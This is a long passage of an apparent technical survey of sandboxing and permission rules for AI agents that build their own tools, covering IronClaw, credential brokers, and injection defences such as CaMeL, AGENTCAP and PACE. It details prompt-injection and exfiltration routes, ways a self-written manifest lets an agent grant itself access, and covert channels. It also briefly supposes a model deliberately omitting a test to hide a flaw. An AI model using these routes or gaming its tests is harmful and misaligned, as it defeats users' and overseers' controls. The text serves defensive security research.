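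Varda and colleagues prefer such wrapper objects to filters on web requests. A filter has to interpret every header and parameter that could change what a request does, while a wrapper that offers only `send` leaves nothing else to interpret. The argument is convincing for services a developer knows well, but someone has to write each wrapper, and one filter can roughly cover many services. Cloudflare supports both, and its filter can insert credentials as IronClaw's host does.

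Isolates depend on V8 having no exploitable flaws. Varda and colleagues acknowledge that such flaws are more common in V8 than in the software that runs virtual machines. The section on escape risk covers this difference.

### Processes for native programs

Some tools need programs that exist only as native code (instructions for the real processor), such as video converters, most compilers and many Python libraries. A native program can use the kernel to do anything its user account is allowed to do, so the kernel has to enforce the tool's limits. A launcher can start each tool in its own process and restrict that process before any of the tool's code runs.

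On Linux, the launcher can combine seccomp and Landlock. seccomp filters system calls, the requests that a process makes to the kernel. The filter can check the type of request and its numeric arguments, but not file names, which are stored in the process's memory, so it can block new network connections but cannot confine a tool to one folder. Landlock, part of Linux since 2021, can confine a tool to one folder, with separate rights for reading, writing and running files. Newer versions of Landlock can also restrict which network ports a tool uses, but not which websites it contacts through them. A process cannot undo either mechanism's restrictions, and any program it starts inherits them.

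The launcher would let a video converter read the source folder and the system libraries it needs and write to an output folder, but would block network connections. If the converter needed one web service, the launcher could give it an open connection to a separate program that makes the requests. The converter would work unmodified because it could still open files by name within those folders.

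Capsicum, introduced in 2010 and part of the FreeBSD operating system since version 9.0, comes closer to the object-capability model. A process enters a mode in which it loses the permissions of its user's account and keeps only the files and connections it already has open. Each of these can have its own limits, such as read-only access. Other processes can send it more open files and connections, which is an introduction in Miller's sense. In the earlier example `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, Capsicum could leave `cat` with only the two open files.

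Programs that expect to open files by name often fail in this mode, so developers have to adapt them. CloudABI, a system for writing portable programs in this style, attracted little interest, and its developers deprecated it in 2020 in favour of WASI. WASI applies the same idea by having the host open files for a module in advance.

### Credentials a tool can use but not read

A tool in its own process may still need an API key, and once the key is in the process's memory, the tool can copy it. Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, keep keys in a broker, a separate local program that makes requests on an agent's behalf. The agent connects to the broker through the operating system, which identifies the calling process, and asks for permission to perform a particular kind of action:

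```
secret:  OPENAI_API_KEY
method:  POST
host:    api.example.com
path:    /v1/chat/completions
body:    must fit the form "chat request"
```

Under its policy, the broker can grant the request, refuse it or require further approval. If the broker grants it, the agent receives a handle. Each use of the handle must include a new sequence number, a random value and the time, so that a recorded request cannot be reused. The broker checks the request against the limits, inserts the key, sends the request, and removes credentials from the response. It also adds an entry to a log designed to reveal tampering.

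Unlike a Macaroon, a CapSeal handle works only in the session that requested it. But if the agent and all its tools share one session, the broker cannot tell them apart, and a formatter could use a handle meant for the mail tool. Preventing this requires a separate process and session for each tool.

The broker also rejects authorisation headers that the caller supplies, because a list of permitted hosts does not restrict which account a tool uses on those hosts. Suppose a tool may contact a storage service and a planted instruction contains an attacker's key for that service. The tool could upload the reports to the attacker's account without contacting any forbidden host. If the broker always uses the user's key, the upload at least goes to the user's account.

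Hiding a key from a program does not limit what the program can do with it. SSH, a protocol for running commands on other computers, already lets a program request signatures from a key it cannot read, and the program can then log in wherever the key works. CapSeal's broker therefore runs the SSH command itself. It fixes the user and host, checks the host's cryptographic identity, restricts how the command can begin, and limits the number of arguments and the length of the output.

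Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two setups in which the agent held the credentials directly. When prompts asked for an API key, both setups revealed it in every trial. CapSeal never did, as expected, since its agent did not have the key. None of the three systems leaked an SSH key or used a credential outside its permitted scope, so the experiment gives no evidence that CapSeal's narrower permissions prevented misuse. All three completed every legitimate task.

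CapSeal added little delay. Over 500 trials of each kind, a web request to a server on the same machine took a median of 0.160 milliseconds directly and 0.309 through CapSeal. An SSH command over an open connection went from 7.470 to 7.678 milliseconds. The local web request took nearly twice as long, but an extra 0.15 milliseconds would hardly matter on a request that crosses the internet.

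## Registering a tool: who decides what it may do

The sandboxes in the previous section all enforce a list of what a tool may access, such as the web addresses IronClaw lets a tool contact or the folders `wasm_agent.py` opens to a module. If the model that wrote the tool also writes this list, even a flawless sandbox will let the tool access whatever the model lists.

Suppose an agent can save files but cannot use the network. It writes a tool and saves it with a manifest, a file that lists the capabilities requested for the tool. The manifest includes a web address. If the host grants everything in the manifest, the tool can contact that address, and so can the agent by calling the tool. The earlier argument that new tools do not extend an agent's reach had one exception, a reference that comes from outside the agent and its tools. Here the host supplies such a reference because the agent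 requested it in a text file. With such a host, an agent that can write to the tools folder can obtain any capability the host is able to grant.

A manifest written by the tool's author can limit the damage if the tool malfunctions or is exploited. Suppose a model writes a document converter and declares access only to the one folder it needs. If a malformed document later exploits a bug in the converter, the attacker can reach only that folder. But the manifest does not restrict an author that asks for too much access, whether by mistake or because of instructions planted in a web page.

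A manifest also needs something to enforce it. According to a comment in the source code of Lex, a system for running extensions, a declaration of no file or network access is "just a string" until the operating system enforces it. In the meantime, Lex requires the user's approval for every extension that runs as a separate process, whatever the extension declares.

### Three rules for granting capabilities

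Let D be the set of capabilities that a tool's manifest declares. Under the *manifest rule*, the host grants all of them:

permissions = D.

This works well enough when a person wrote the manifest or read it before installing the tool, but if an agent wrote it and nobody read it, the agent has decided what its own tool may do.

Under the *intersection rule*, someone other than the author chooses a second set, G, and the tool gets only what appears in both:

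permissions = D ∩ G.

Rustic AI's *trust and capabilities* describes this rule for plugins. The host removes any declared capability that it did not grant, and it cannot grant one that the plugin did not declare. The second restriction helps when one policy covers many tools. If an organisation lets its tools read reports, send mail and fetch pages from one site, a tool that declares only the ability to read reports cannot send mail or fetch pages.

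The intersection rule works only if G is independent of the author. An agent that can edit the policy file can choose G as well as D. If a user approves every manifest as it appears, G equals D, and the intersection rule gives the same result as the manifest rule. The section on costs covers how often people approve without looking. A policy that lets every tool contact any website also lets the author choose which website a tool contacts.

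Under the *caller rule*, the registry stores code without any capabilities, and each caller passes in what the call needs:

permissions during a call ⊆ what the caller holds.

The caller of TACIT's `countMentions` function has to open a folder and pass it in. A tool like this may still have a manifest, but the manifest only lists what callers must supply, like a parameter list.

The caller rule is awkward for tools that run on a schedule, since nobody calls them when they run. The scheduler then has to hold the capabilities, and someone has to decide which ones it gets. The rule also requires a way to pass capabilities, which IronClaw's interface lacked in the versions described earlier because its tools exchanged only text.

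Signed tokens can fill that gap. Tenuo, a library for authorising AI agents, issues tokens called warrants, whose scope can only shrink as one program delegates them to another. A warrant is useless without the matching private key, so a tool does less harm by leaking a warrant into an email than by leaking a Macaroon. According to Tenuo, a service can verify a warrant in under 50 microseconds without contacting the issuer. But a tool that holds both the warrant and the key can still do everything the warrant allows.

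### How IronClaw builds a tool

The source code of IronClaw 0.24.0 shows how an agent's request becomes a compiled tool:

1. The agent calls `build_software` with a description of the tool it wants. The user has to approve this call unless automatic approval is on for the session.
2. A model turns the description into a structured request, which includes a list of the capabilities the tool needs, such as access to the web or the workspace.
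3. The builder creates an empty project folder and gives the model a shell, web requests and four tools for reading and changing files.
4. The model writes the tool in Rust, following a template in its prompt. The prompt also instructs it to put a capabilities file next to the compiled module "to grant capabilities".
5. The model compiles and tests the tool with the shell.

IronClaw's manifest is its capabilities file. The example in the prompt requests one web host, one API key and the workspace, without naming any folders inside the workspace.

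The list of capabilities in the structured request has no effect on this file. The builder doesn't include the list in the model's prompt or compare the finished file with it. If the structured request listed only the workspace, the tool's file could still include a request for web access.

During the build, the model has much more power than the finished tool will have. According to IronClaw's documentation, shell commands require approval by default, but the build loop runs each command without checking whether it needs approval. Approving one build can therefore allow dozens of commands. The loop also does not confine the model to the project folder. If a page downloaded during the build misleads the model, the model can do damage before the tool exists. Any limits at this stage have to come from the shell tool's own checks or from a container around it.

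The builder also relies on the model to decide when the tool is finished. Once the model has used a tool, any message from it that contains the letters "complete" ends the build as a success, even "the build is still incomplete". Settings for validating the module and running its tests are on by default, but the build loop never reads them. It always reports zero tests passed and zero failed, whatever the model did in the shell.

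### Whether the drafted permissions take effect

The documentation and the code differ on what happens next. According to IronClaw's *building tools*, the agent writes the code and the capabilities file, compiles the tool, installs it and makes it available. The longer documentation page also describes the tool as registered for immediate use.

IronClaw 0.24.0's settings turn on automatic registration by default, but the builder's code ignores the setting and returns `registered: false` in every result. The settings also name no output folder for finished tools, so the module and its capabilities file stay in the build folder. The code is better evidence here than the documentation. The same documentation page lists levels of user approval that differ from those in the code, so it may describe another version or a plan.

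The permissions that the model drafts therefore do nothing until the tool is installed. According to IronClaw's command reference, the command `ironclaw tool install` installs the tool and finds its capabilities file automatically. A person or a model with shell access can run this command, and a model that can write to the tools folder could copy the two files there itself.

When IronClaw loads that folder, it pairs each module with the capabilities file of the same name. It checks the tool's name, the file's format and the version of the interface, and then registers the tool with the permissions in the file. The loading function has no step for approving the permissions and no record of who wrote them.

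According to the front page of NEAR AI's *IronClaw*, tools can make web requests "only to explicitly approved hosts and paths". That is true if a person reads the tool's manifest, the capabilities file, before installing the tool, but if the agent installs it, the model has approved its own hosts.

Other parts of the file matter even more than the hosts. The sample in IronClaw's documentation lets a WebAssembly tool call `shell` and `read_file`. The tool's module stays inside its sandbox, but it can have a program outside the sandbox run commands. Unless the host program prompts the user at that point, the sandbox offers little protection.

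Each tool's capabilities file also determines which secret the host inserts for which website, according to *wasm sandbox*, another page of IronClaw's documentation. The tool never sees the secret, but an author who writes the file could pair the user's GitHub token with a website it chose, and the host would send the token there. Preventing this requires a separate record of which services each secret is for, kept outside the author's control.

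The fix would be fairly small. IronClaw could keep a second file of grants where neither the builder's shell nor the agent can write, and load each tool with only the permissions that appear in both files. The existing code for checking web addresses and paths would not have to change.

### What version 1.0 adds

NEAR AI replaced this design in July 2026. *Introducing IronClaw 1.0* (2026) describes a program called the guard that sits between the part of the agent that decides and the part that acts. Every action goes through the guard, including actions by capabilities added later. The agent asks for explicit approval before sensitive actions. It still builds a new sandboxed tool when it lacks a capability, and reuses the tool afterwards.

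A single checkpoint prevents the kind of mistake seen in version 0.24.0, where the build loop ran tools by a route that skipped the approval check. It does not determine who writes the permissions that the guard checks each action against. If the model drafts them and nobody else reviews them, the guard will consistently enforce the model's draft. Sensitive actions need approval from an independent person, but NEAR AI does not specify which actions count as sensitive.

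Version 1.0 does at least save its progress continuously, so a task that stops for permission can resume later instead of starting again. This makes it more practical to ask a person about a new tool's permissions when the agent builds the tool overnight.

It is less clear how tool building works in the new version. NEAR AI's release notes list skills, subagents and scheduled automations among the features, but no tool builder. According to the notes, the new version is a fresh installation that cannot import settings or secrets from the old program, so at least the old shared list of credentials does not carry over.

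NEAR AI also says that people can share the tools they build across an organisation, so that colleagues don't have to solve the same problem again. It does not specify whose authority a shared tool uses. If the tool runs with its author's credentials, every colleague who calls it can use the author's access. If it runs with the caller's credentials, one bad tool can act with the access of everyone who calls it. Administrators cannot see individual workspaces by default, so they could review a shared tool only if its code and permissions appeared somewhere else.

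### One tool and two agents

In a hypothetical example, two agents share a registry. A research agent can read public web pages and write to a scratch folder. A finance agent can read the payroll and send mail. The research agent writes a tool, `tidy_table`, which takes a table as text and lines up its columns. While drafting the tool, the agent read a web page that contained planted instructions, so the code also sends a copy of every table to an outside address. A month later, the finance agent finds the tool in the registry and uses it on the payroll.

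Under the manifest rule, the host lets the request through because the research agent wrote the outside address into the manifest, and the payroll leaks. The tool doesn't have to escape the sandbox, because the sandbox's configuration allows the request. The research agent could also get the payroll without the finance agent, by writing another tool, requesting access to the payroll folder in that tool's manifest, and calling the tool itself.

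Under the intersection rule, a reviewer sees a request for web access from a tool that lines up columns, and refuses it. The tool then gets no capabilities, so when the finance agent calls it, its attempt to send the table fails. The reviewer only had to notice that the request did not match the tool's purpose, without finding the malicious line or even reading the code.

Suppose a tool converts salaries between currencies, so the reviewer lets it fetch exchange rates from one site. The tool can now send salaries to that site by including them in the URLs it requests. Whether they reach an attacker depends on who can read the site's logs.

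The intersection rule also attaches permissions to the tool regardless of who calls it. If a reviewer grants a tool access to the payroll because the finance agent needs it, the research agent can call the same tool and read the result, making the tool a confused deputy. The host therefore has to restrict who may call each tool or check the caller's permissions too.

Under the caller rule, the finance agent passes `tidy_table` the text of the table and no references, so the tool cannot send the text anywhere. The research agent can also call the tool, but it has no payroll to pass. Neither agent gains anything from the other's access. The weak point is the finance agent's judgement, because its model may supply a mail sender if the tool's description lists one as necessary for reporting errors.

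| Rule | The finance agent calls the tool | The research agent calls the tool | Who can add permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifest | The tool has whatever its author declared | The same, including access the research agent lacks | The author |
| Intersection | The tool has what the reviewer allowed | The same, unless the host also checks the caller | The reviewer |
| Caller | The tool has what the finance agent passes | The tool has what the research agent passes | Each caller, from what it holds |

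A host can combine these. It might let a reviewer set an upper limit for each tool and let callers pass capabilities only within that limit:

permissions during a call = D ∩ G ∩ what the caller passes.

Then a misled finance agent could not give `tidy_table` a mail sender, because the reviewer never allowed one. The drawback of the combination is that some tools are useful precisely because they can do something their callers cannot. For example, a tool might let the research agent learn the average salary without seeing individual salaries. Such a tool needs its own capability, and someone has to check that it reveals only averages, just as someone has to check any wrapper.

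None of the rules protects the table's contents. `tidy_table` could swap two employees' bank account numbers and return a neatly aligned table. It needs no capabilities to do this, because the finance agent gives it the table and uses what it returns.

### Changes after approval

The usual way to stop an approval from carrying over to changed code is to use a hash, a short value computed from a file's contents that changes whenever the contents change. The approval record can contain the hashes of the code and the manifest, and the host can block the tool from loading if either hash differs, until someone approves the new version.

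IronClaw 0.22.0 verifies that a tool's compiled module is intact before registering it from the database. This catches a module that someone altered in storage, but it does not show that anybody approved the original. In version 0.24.0, the function that loads tools from a folder does not compare hashes. A separate developer mode compares the modification times of two copies of a tool and loads the newer build.

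Names offer little protection either. IronClaw's registry in version 0.22.0 has a list of 42 built-in names, such as `shell`, that a new tool may not take. A new tool with any other name already in use silently replaces the old one. A listed name is protected only if IronClaw also marked it as built-in at startup, and the function that registers `build_software` does not mark it. As the code stands, a new tool with that name could replace the builder.

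For jobs that run without a user, IronClaw 0.24.0 uses a list of the tools each job may call. The list identifies tools by name, so a tool stays on it even after someone rewrites the tool's code. Ordinary tool calls need no approval by default, on the grounds that most tools run in a sandbox. That reasoning holds only if someone other than the tool's author decided what the sandbox allows.

IronClaw can also rewrite tools by itself. In version 0.22.0, a background task looks for tools that have failed at least five times and has the builder rebuild them. The request to the builder includes the tool's name, the number of failures and the last error message, but not the original description of what the tool should do. In version 0.24.0, the builder also deletes any earlier project folder with the same name, so the model starts from an empty folder and writes a new capabilities file along with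 the new code.

Changing a tool in response to a failure is risky. If the error message quotes a reply from a website, whoever runs the website can show text to a model that has a shell, and can choose when by making the tool fail. The repair code doesn't ask the user first. It also marks the tool as repaired even if the builder did not register the new version, so the broken one may still be in use.

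Asking for approval after every edit would be tiresome when an agent revises its tools daily. The host could instead accept a new version automatically if it declares no capability beyond the old version's permissions, and ask for approval otherwise. For example, a repaired formatter would go straight back into use, but one that newly declared web access would have to wait for approval. A new version could still misuse the old permissions, so it seems better to review every version of a tool that can make payments or delete data.

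Hashes also cannot detect a change in behaviour when a tool downloads instructions and follows them, because its code stays the same. A grant still limits what the tool can do, since the tool cannot download a capability. Hashes matter less under the caller rule because an altered tool has no permissions of its own. The remaining risk is that its callers are used to trusting it.

### Names and descriptions that mislead

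An agent chooses tools by their descriptions. In version 0.22.0, IronClaw's registry gives the model each tool's name, description and parameters, but not its permissions. The finance agent would see that `tidy_table` lines up columns, but not that it is allowed to contact an outside address.

The tool's description also comes from its author. IronClaw 0.24.0 reads it from the capabilities file, which also contains the permissions. One model can therefore write the code, the permissions and the description that persuades other agents to use the tool.

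A registry could show the permissions it enforces next to the author's description. An entry such as "Lines up columns; may contact stats.example.net" would give a careful model, or a person, a reason to hesitate. This would take almost no extra work, because the host already has the information.

Tool descriptions are also part of the model's input, so they can contain planted instructions. A description that ends with "always run this before sending mail" might lead the model to call the tool often, and an instruction to forward the agent's files might lead it to forward them with another tool. Limiting the tool that has the description does not help in that second case, because the agent acts with its own authority, so only limits on the agent itself would contain the damage.

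How a tool runs can be just as hard to see. IronClaw's *Tool System* compares its WebAssembly tools with external MCP servers, which run as separate, unsandboxed processes with full system access. Both look the same to the model, so a developer can swap one for the other without any change visible to the agent. This is convenient for developers, as the guide says, but an agent that has come to rely on a confined `tidy_table` could end up calling an unconfined one.

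### What stays behind after a call or a removal

If one running copy of `tidy_table` served both agents, it could store the finance agent's payroll data and leak it to the research agent. IronClaw prevents this by using fresh instances. If a tool needs to keep an index between calls, each caller could give it a storage folder. The finance agent's data would then stay in a folder that the research agent cannot pass to the tool.

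Under the caller rule, using a fresh instance of the tool for each call also stops it from saving a mail sender for later calls. Where fresh instances are too slow, the caller can pass a forwarder in place of the mail sender and switch it off when the call ends.

Removing a tool from the registry may leave some of its authority in place. When IronClaw 0.22.0 registers a WebAssembly tool, it copies the tool's credential settings into a shared list that the agent's general web tool also uses. A credential granted for one purpose then becomes available to a tool that can make many kinds of requests. The registry's removal function deletes the tool but not these settings, so unless other code cleans them up, the agent can keep making requests with the credential after the tool is removed.

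The code copies a new tool's credential settings even when the registry rejects the tool, for example because it is named `shell` and would replace the built-in one. User approval may still prevent harm. A comment in version 0.24.0 gives web requests that use credentials as an example of calls that should always prompt the user.

The removal function also leaves the tool's files on disk, so unless something deletes them, IronClaw would register the tool again the next time it loads the folder. Any call already running continues. Removing a tool properly therefore means deleting its files, stopping its running copies and withdrawing every credential it introduced. This is much easier if the host handed out forwarders.

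### Faults that pass the author's own tests

Most bad tools will probably come from mistakes. The 2025 paper *Your Agent May Misevolve* found that agents can become less safe as they change themselves, even when they use strong models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. It reported, among other problems, that agents unintentionally introduced vulnerabilities when they created and reused tools.

An agent's own tests are a weak defence against such mistakes, because the same model usually writes both the code and the tests. Suppose it writes a tool that compresses a file by pasting the file's name into a shell command. It tests the tool on `report.txt`, and the test passes. If someone later supplies a file named `report.txt; rm -r ~`, the shell compresses the report and then deletes the user's home directory. If the model overlooked such names when writing the code, its tests are unlikely to include them.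 A model with aims of its own could also deliberately leave out a test that would reveal the flaw.

Least authority contains this fault well. If the tool runs as a WebAssembly module that can read one file and write another, it has no shell to run the second command. If it runs as a native process confined to one folder, the command can destroy only what is in that folder. Both limits hold even if nobody has found the bug and the author never tested for it.

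Limiting permissions does much less for a tool that has a fault in its main job. Suppose a tool needs to post the weekly summary in the team's private channel, but the model confuses that channel with the public one. If the grant covers both channels, the tool will publish the summary without exceeding its permissions. If the grant covers only the private channel, the attempt will fail with an error. But if the task requires posting in both channels, the grant must cover both and can't prevent a summary from being posted in the wrong one.

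A reviewer should work out what the task needs before reading the manifest. A weekly summary, for example, needs access to one folder and one channel. If the reviewer starts with a model's list of eleven plausible permissions, each with a reason attached, it is harder to decide which ones to remove.

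## Harm done with authority that was properly granted

Suppose a user asks an agent to read their mail every Friday and post any announcements of talks to a public website. The agent needs permission to read mail and to post, so a careful reviewer would grant both. One Friday, a stranger sends the user an email instructing the agent to add the user's latest password-reset link to the page, and the agent does so. The mail service and the website each check the agent's permissions and correctly allow its actions, so the link is published.

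*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three conditions that together make this kind of theft easy: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Access to an inbox meets the first two, because an inbox is private and anyone can write to it. The third is easy to overlook. A tool that only loads images can leak data through the URL it requests, and so can a link the user clicks.

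In one of Willison's examples, a single MCP server for the code-hosting site GitHub met all three conditions because it could read issues filed by strangers, read private projects, and publish proposed code changes. Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes a similar attack on Antigravity, Google's programming environment. Instructions hidden in one-pixel type on a web page led the model to collect passwords and code from the user's workspace and send them out by opening a malicious site in a browser.

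Vendors fixed almost all the cases Willison collected, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. They cannot do this for users who combine tools from different sources, so Willison advises those users to avoid letting all the conditions occur together. This advice is hard to follow when an agent writes its own tools, since any new tool might supply the missing condition.

### What least authority leaves open

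*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) measured how much of this harm remains when an agent holds only the authority its task needs. Each agent ran as an isolated program on seL4, a small capability-based operating-system kernel, and could call only the functions it had capabilities for. In the banking and Slack parts of AgentDojo, planted instructions succeeded in 48% of 747 trials when the agent could call every function, and in 7% when it could call only those its task required.

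All the remaining successful attacks used functions that the user's own task needed. In about half of them, the agent had `send_money` so that it could pay a bill, and it used the function to pay the attacker. A wrapper that pays only one company would have stopped these attacks, but someone would have to know which company before the agent read the bill.

Alhindi also replaced the model with a script that made every call the attacker wanted. The kernel stopped 181 of 248 attacks, and the other 67 succeeded using granted functions. Alhindi notes that these results are a best case because the grants came from the benchmark's own solutions. Someone choosing grants before knowing the task would probably grant more functions.

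Dividing the work among several agents does not necessarily help. Alhindi built a team of agents that pays a company's suppliers. One agent reads email, others check invoices against private records, approve payments and make them, and a coordinator maintains the list of suppliers' bank accounts. Each agent follows Meta's Rule of Two, which is close to Willison's advice: no single agent should combine all three of untrusted input, private data, and the power to change something or send data out. But the agents pass text to each other. Alhindi sent the team an email containing an instruction for any AI assistant to change a supplier's bank account. The instruction reached the coordinator in 23 of 40 runs, and in 7 of those the coordinator changed the account.

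A check run before the system started had flagged four of the five agents as open to this risk. The check maps which agents can pass text to which, and flags any agent that can change something and that both untrusted text and private data can reach. Alhindi then replaced the email agent with a small parser that returns only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In 40 further runs, no part of the note reached any agent. This repair works because the team needs only a few fixed fields. It would not work for a team that summarises customers' complaints, which has to read what the customers wrote.

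### Safe parts that combine into something unsafe

Spera (2026) gives the general form of this problem in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, and uses "capability" for anything a system can do, such as recognising speech or querying a database. An object capability is different: it is a reference that one program can pass to another, weaken or make revocable. In Spera's model, a system keeps any ability it gains.

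The model consists of a set of abilities and a list of rules. A rule S → T means that a system with all the abilities in S also gains those in T. Starting from a set A, one applies the rules until they add nothing new, and calls the result the closure of A, or cl(A). If F is the set of forbidden abilities, then

A is safe if cl(A) ∩ F = ∅.

The mail example needs only one rule, {read mail, post} → {leak mail}, with "leak mail" forbidden. An agent that can only read mail is safe, and so is one that can only post. An agent that can do both can leak mail, so the combined set is unsafe. This is essentially Spera's whole proof that two safe sets can have an unsafe union. The proof requires a rule with at least two preconditions, because if every rule had only one, anything the combined set could reach would already be reachable from one of its parts. Spera acknowledges that logicians and security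 researchers already knew of this phenomenon, and presents the contribution as a precise account of it for AI agents.

Rules with several preconditions seem to be common. Spera reports that 42.6% of 900 records of agents using tools contained at least one such rule, though those records were not necessarily dangerous. The origin of the records is unclear because *Safety is Non-Compositional* attributes them to two public benchmarks, while *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026) describes them as sessions from a telecommunications deployment.

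Checking one set of tools is fast. With n abilities, m rules and at most k preconditions per rule, computing the closure takes time proportional to n + mk. Listing every minimal unsafe combination in advance can take far longer. For example, if a harm requires one ability from each of twenty pairs, there are over a million such combinations.

Both papers also appear to be mistaken in stating that deciding whether a given set of abilities is a minimal unsafe combination is coNP-complete, which would make a fast general method unlikely. Every subset of a safe set is safe, so it is enough to check that the set is unsafe and that removing any single ability makes it safe. For a set of ten abilities, that takes eleven closure computations.

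The second paper proves that these rules are equivalent to a simple form of Datalog, a logic language for querying databases. The mail rule becomes:

has(read mail) ∧ has(post) ⇒ forbidden.

Database researchers already have methods for updating an answer when a rule changes, and Spera applies them to a fuller audit that also lists which abilities a system could safely add. Recomputing the audit takes time proportional to n(n + mk). For an update, the first n becomes the number of entries the change affects, so updating is much faster when a registry gains one tool that interacts with few others.

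Spera's result is a good argument against approving tools one at a time. A reviewer who approves a mail reader and later a posting tool may have approved a leak without noticing. But the result does not count against least authority, because in Spera's model taking away an ability never makes a safe system unsafe. Object capabilities can also separate abilities that Spera's check would combine, provided that nothing, including the agent, carries text between the mail reader and the posting tool.

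Writing the rules is the harder problem. Spera's algorithms take them as given, so someone still has to recognise that a new tool could complete a harmful combination.

Once people know which combinations of actions are dangerous, they can forbid them while the agent runs. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested such limits and observed no data theft in AgentDojo's four domains, even with a fully compromised model. The limits lowered the task completion rate by 8.6 percentage points. A complete ban on combining mail reading with website posting would stop an agent whose job requires both.

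### Following where data came from

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, allows such combinations but controls which data can pass between the steps. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. A "privileged" model sees only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts what the plan needs. For the Friday task, the plan might be:

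```
mail  = read_mail()
talks = quarantined_model("List the talks announced", mail)
publish(talks)
```

The planted instruction cannot add a step because the model that wrote the plan never sees the email. It can still influence the contents of `talks`, which was the flaw in Willison's earlier two-model design. CaMeL's interpreter therefore labels each new value with the values it came from and who may read it. Its designers call these labels capabilities, which is another meaning of the word. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels, and it might allow an email to a trusted address but ask the user about an address that the quarantined model found in a message.

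In the Friday task, the policy for `publish` can detect that `talks` came from private mail. But the reset link and the talks the user wants to publish both came from there, so the labels don't distinguish between them. Either a person has to approve the page or the plan has to restrict what it publishes, perhaps to dates and room numbers.

In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) report that CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks, and they identify gaps in its protection. It treats the user's request as trusted, although an attacker may have persuaded the user to paste it in. It does not check the final answer, which could repeat a planted instruction to the user. It also leaves covert channels open. For example, if a plan requests a harmless web page as many times as the value of a secret number, anyone who reads the site's log can learn the number by counting the requests.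 Neither Willison nor Tallam and Miller report tests with adaptive attackers, who study a defence and change their attack to get around it.

### Checking each call before it takes effect

Other systems let one model read everything and check the calls it proposes. Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, put a policy engine between the agent and its MCP tools. Suppose a model reads a bank statement containing a planted instruction and proposes a payment to the attacker. The engine checks, among other things, that:

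- the payment tool is in its catalogue, and the model has declared a permitted purpose, such as paying a bill;
- the agent has already obtained permission for any required earlier step, such as reading the balance;
- the new permission would not complete a forbidden combination with others the agent holds;
- the recipient does not come solely from untrusted content.

The declared purpose is weak evidence, since a misled model can declare a false one. The recipient check stops this payment because the attacker's account appears only in the statement. If the user had typed the account number, the payment would have passed. When every check succeeds, the engine issues a signed token, which in the example policy is valid for one payment within 30 seconds.

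The forbidden combinations are much like Spera's rules, and an analyser checks them before deployment. In a customer-service policy with eight permissions, the analyser checked all 28 pairs and found none that combined sensitive data with outside communication. It also found that the agent could never delete a customer's record, because the policy required and prohibited the same combination. Token expiry may be a weakness, because text stays in the model's input after the token expires. If the engine counts only unexpired tokens, an agent could read private mail, wait, and then obtain permission to post.

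Suresh and Gao wrote a policy for each AgentDojo domain and fixed it before running the tests. With GPT-4o, attacks succeeded in 45.6% of 949 trials without AGENTCAP and 5.1% with it. With GPT-5.4, the success rate fell from 33.2% to zero. On InjecAgent, another benchmark of planted instructions, it fell from 23.2% to 8.6% with GPT-4o and from 12.0% to zero with GPT-5.4. The attacks that still succeeded either needed only a text answer or used arguments and data fields that the policy did not protect. Suresh and Gao leave adaptive attackers to future work, so the zeros apply only to the benchmarks' fixed attacks.

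*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines two checks. A path check records where data came from and blocks a call if untrusted or protected data would flow into an unsafe effect. An effect check works out what the call would change, using a schema that describes what each tool's operations and arguments do. It then compares those changes with what the user's request authorises.

Li and colleagues tested these checks separately on a sample of AgentDojo cases. The path check alone stopped every attack but reduced the share of tasks completed from 76.8% to 13.6%. The effect check alone also stopped every attack, and the agent completed 64.6% of tasks. The full system completed 67.2%. In the full system, the effect check can restore a call that the path check blocked. This makes the agent usable, but the proof that unsafe data cannot reach a call does not cover restored calls.

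Li and colleagues also reran CaMeL on the full benchmark. The table gives AgentDojo results for all three systems.

| System and model | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | Completed tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, Qwen-3.8-27B | 48.0% | 0.3% | 27.5 points |
| CaMeL, GPT-5.6-luna | 100% | 36.1% | 16.8 points |
| AGENTCAP, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AGENTCAP, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
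| PACE, Qwen-3.8-27B | 48.0% | 0% | 2.9 points |
| PACE, GPT-5.6-luna | 100% | 8.1% | 1.7 points |

The rows for CaMeL and PACE show whichever group of attacks worked best, so they are not directly comparable with AGENTCAP's. CaMeL's results also come from the developers of a competing system and depend on how those developers configured CaMeL.

PACE did less well on a harder version of InjecAgent, where 30.8% of attacks still succeeded with GPT-5.6-luna. It lowered task completion by at most about three percentage points across the full benchmarks, but in a smaller sample from one of them, AgentDyn, completion halved from 66.7% to 33.3%.

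PACE is the only one of the three with a reported adaptive test. An automated search had up to 50 attempts at each of 30 targets, and it succeeded on 21 without PACE and on none with it. Zero successes on 30 targets is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 11%. Every target lay outside what the user had authorised, so the result is encouraging about attempts to exceed the user's request but provides little evidence about misuse of authority that the request grants.

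### When the agent writes the tool

All three systems depend on someone describing each tool in advance. CaMeL has a policy function for each tool, AGENTCAP rejects tools that are missing from its catalogue, and PACE blocks operations without a schema. A newly written tool is therefore unusable until it has a description. If the model writes that description, the problem with manifests returns, because the model could declare that the tool's output is trustworthy or fail to mention that it sends data out.

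An accurate description of a tool's inputs and outputs can leave out what the tool does internally. The malicious `tidy_table` from the previous section takes text and returns text, but its code also sends a copy elsewhere. Li and colleagues acknowledge that PACE cannot detect calls a tool makes internally.

Reading the code is not always enough either. Li and colleagues describe a mail skill whose code sends whatever text the model supplies, with written instructions on how to compose it. The instructions tell the model to fill in a template in the harmless version and to copy a password in the malicious one. Both versions have the same code, so a reviewer who reads only the code cannot tell them apart. This matters for agents like Hermes, whose skills combine instructions with scripts.

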